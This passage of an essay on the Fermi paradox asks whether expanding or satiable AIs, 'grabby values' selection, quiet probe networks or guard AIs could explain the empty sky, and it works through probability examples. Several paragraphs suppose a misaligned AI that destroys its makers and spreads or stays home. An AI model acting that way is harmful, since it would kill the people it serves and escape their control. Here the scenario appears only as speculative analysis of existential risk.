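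Vallstrom also infers the values of aliens from the fact that we see none. If old societies were utilitarian, he reasons, they would have come here to relieve suffering and increase happiness, so they are probably not utilitarian. He says this assumes that old societies are likely to exist or to have existed. If there have never been any, we can't learn anything about their values from their absence.

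Another shared cause might be rationality. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will hand their big decisions to AI, which will see no point in spreading through the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that an AI might drop such projects but points out that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge could have good reasons to send out backups.

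The shared cause might also be a limit on growth rather than a goal. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that the usual reasoning about alien colonists assumes rapid, often exponential, growth, which human societies have rarely if ever sustained. Societies that use resources faster than they can replace them have to slow down or collapse, as may have happened on Easter Island. If the same is true across a galaxy, the lack of visible aliens rules out only civilisations that grow fast and survive. Others might have always grown slowly, or collapsed and left ruins we haven't found.

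Slow growth could explain why we see no alien machines only if it were very slow. If an AI set out from one edge of the galaxy five billion years ago and still hasn't reached the other, a hundred thousand light years away, it has averaged less than six kilometres a second, including its stops. Voyager 1, a probe launched in 1977, is leaving the solar system at about seventeen kilometres a second. An AI that stopped after a few systems fits what we see better than one that is still growing slowly, and a satiable goal would give it a reason to stop.

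Vallstrom rejects unsustainable growth as an explanation. Overusing a shared resource is a failure to cooperate, and he expects evolution to favour societies that avoid such failures. Whether or not he is right about societies, the problem seems less serious for a single AI that controls its planet. It doesn't have to grow exponentially to acquire a great many stars, and it can plan its use of fuel over a billion years.

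*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online post, makes a similar argument. It assumes that humanity isn't unique, so something must stop civilisations like ours from growing. The post puts this limit within another five to seven powers of ten of growth, a bit less than humanity has grown so far. It doesn't identify the limit, which might be self-destruction. Any such limit would have to stop AIs as well as their makers before they became visible.

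### AIs that want more space end up with more of it

Even if nearly all AIs were satiable, most of the stars under AI control might belong to the few that weren't. If 999 out of a thousand AIs kept one star system each and the other took a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the satiable AIs would make up 99.9 per cent of the total but hold only about one hundred-millionth of the stars. This is often called the "grabby values" argument. In a competition for space, AIs with values that drive expansion end up controlling most of it, however rare they were at the start.

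Anyone searching the sky for AIs would easily miss the 999 that stay home but would probably notice the one that expands. An empty sky is therefore good evidence that expanding AIs are rare, but weak evidence about whether any AIs have stayed home.

Among the AIs that do expand, selection would also favor the less cautious. An AI that dislikes suffering has to make sure that its robots don't feel pain and that it won't start a war with anyone it meets. A rival without these concerns can leave at once. If caution halves an AI's speed, it covers only an eighth of the volume in the same time. The cautious AI could take the stars first and decide later what to do with them, but it would have to make decisions about its robots before sending them.

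The same thing could happen within one AI's territory if its machines' goals drifted. In the example above of a guard occupying a buffer of 69 star systems, any machines whose goals shifted toward expansion would copy themselves while the others did not. The rest of the guard would have to stop them early or end up outnumbered.

Satiable AIs might prevent this kind of selection by force. In the exchange on X, Leech gave informal odds to various silent outcomes, including one in which satisficers hold off maximisers. A satisficer with a single star system might defend it, but a maximiser could still take the rest of the galaxy, and we would see the result. To keep the galaxy quiet, satisficers would need guards near most of the stars where a maximiser might arise, so they would have to spread across the galaxy themselves without visibly changing it.

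### Could a guard be nearby without our noticing?

In the quiet expansion Ivliev describes, an AI that could run and repair its own industry in space could send out small probes carrying archives, instruments and perhaps the genetic information of living things. The probes would use little energy and lie dormant for long periods. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre above Earth's atmosphere in nine hours. A programme that launched one probe a year for ten thousand years could visit all of the roughly ten thousand star systems within a hundred light years. If each probe built two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

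Ivliev thinks such backups are worth having if

*pV* > *c*

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation without backups, *V* is the value of its survival and its knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is tiny, nearly any concern for survival is enough. But the formula leaves out the danger that the probes might become rivals, and it applies only if a backup preserves what the AI cares about, which a distant archive couldn't do for Earth itself.

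If even one old civilisation in our part of the galaxy had reached this stage, Ivliev would expect some of its probes to be in or near the solar system. He infers that there probably wasn't one, rather than that quiet machines surround us. He rejects the idea that every advanced civilisation refuses to expand, because their values would differ and a small minority could seed a large region. The formula *s*ⁿ expresses the same point, but both arguments are weaker if a shared cause makes the civilisations' values alike.

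How easily we could find a guard depends mainly on how much energy it uses. If it used as much power in each of its 69 systems as Earth absorbs from the Sun, its total would be about 2 parts in 100 million of a Sun-like star's output, and its waste heat would be far too faint to notice. At the other extreme, it might enclose each star completely. A shell around a Sun-like star, as wide as Earth's orbit, would be about 120 °C and would glow in the infrared. Vallstrom notes that astronomers have searched our neighbourhood for such shells and found none.

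Searches of whole galaxies would miss even the enclosed stars. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which used data from the WISE space telescope to look for galaxies where technology had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. It found no obvious cases. But 69 stars are less than a billionth of the stars in a galaxy like ours, so enclosing them all would hardly change the galaxy's light.

The guard's home planet might be easier to find. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest looking for gases such as oxygen and methane, which together are a good sign of life. We might detect those gases if an AI had kept its makers and their planet healthy, but we couldn't tell from them that an AI was in charge. If the AI had moved everybody into computers, there might be no living planet to find.

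We might also search closer to Earth. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that probes one to ten metres across could be in the asteroid belt without our having noticed. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for small, inactive objects, and checking the night sides of nearby planets for artificial light. A careful search that found nothing would count against quiet expansion much more than another survey of galaxies would. It would count less against the possibility that an AI had never left home.

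Our own history is some evidence that no nearby guard destroys possible rivals early. Earth's atmosphere has contained plenty of oxygen for around two billion years, so anyone in the galaxy with a good enough telescope has had time to notice life here. Yet nobody has stopped us from evolving or from building AI. But a guard that waits until somebody launches an interstellar probe would have had no reason to act yet.

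### Is it likelier that nobody is there?

If no other civilisation has built a powerful AI within range, *n* is zero and the silence needs no further explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg summarises his work with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying factors such as how often life begins. Some of these factors are extremely uncertain, and when the three accounted for this, they found a large probability of little or no alien life, even with optimistic estimates from earlier research.

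This possibility makes it harder to infer from silence that AIs stay at home. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that there are no other AIs within range and a 70 per cent chance that there are a hundred. If there are a hundred, suppose there is a one per cent chance that a shared cause keeps them all at home, and that otherwise *s* is 0.9. After we see an empty sky, the chance that there are no other AIs within range rises to about 98 per cent, and the chance of a shared cause is only about 2 per cent. If we had instead given a shared cause even odds among the hundred AIs, it would now be slightly more likely than their absence, at 54 per cent to 46. We would be certain to see silence under either explanation, so which is more likely depends on how plausible each was to begin with.

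The answer also affects how worried we should be about our own future. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) starts from the premise that misaligned AI and the Great Filter can't both be what threatens us, for the reason given in the visibility objection. He concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both dangers than with convincing evidence for only one.

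A simple example, not taken from Miller, shows how this could be true. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI will destroy us and spread, a 30 per cent chance that some other filter lies ahead, and a 40 per cent chance that we are safe. Suppose also that there is a 90 per cent chance that our methods for judging danger are sound, meaning they raise an alarm about every real danger and no others. Otherwise they are worthless, and each alarm goes off at random half the time. If only the AI alarm goes off, it is probably right, and our chance of being safe is about 3 per cent. If both go off, our methods must be worthless, because at most one of the dangers can be real. The alarms then tell us nothing, so our chance of being safe is 40 per cent, as it was at the start.

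A misaligned AI that destroyed its makers and never let anything leave the planet would be both dangers at once. If we give this possibility a 5 per cent chance and lower our initial chance of being safe to 35 per cent, two alarms no longer prove that our methods are worthless. After both alarms, our chance of being safe is 12.5 per cent and our chance of facing the stay-at-home AI is 66 per cent. But for such an AI to be the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation that got this far would have to build one, so even 5 per cent may be too high.
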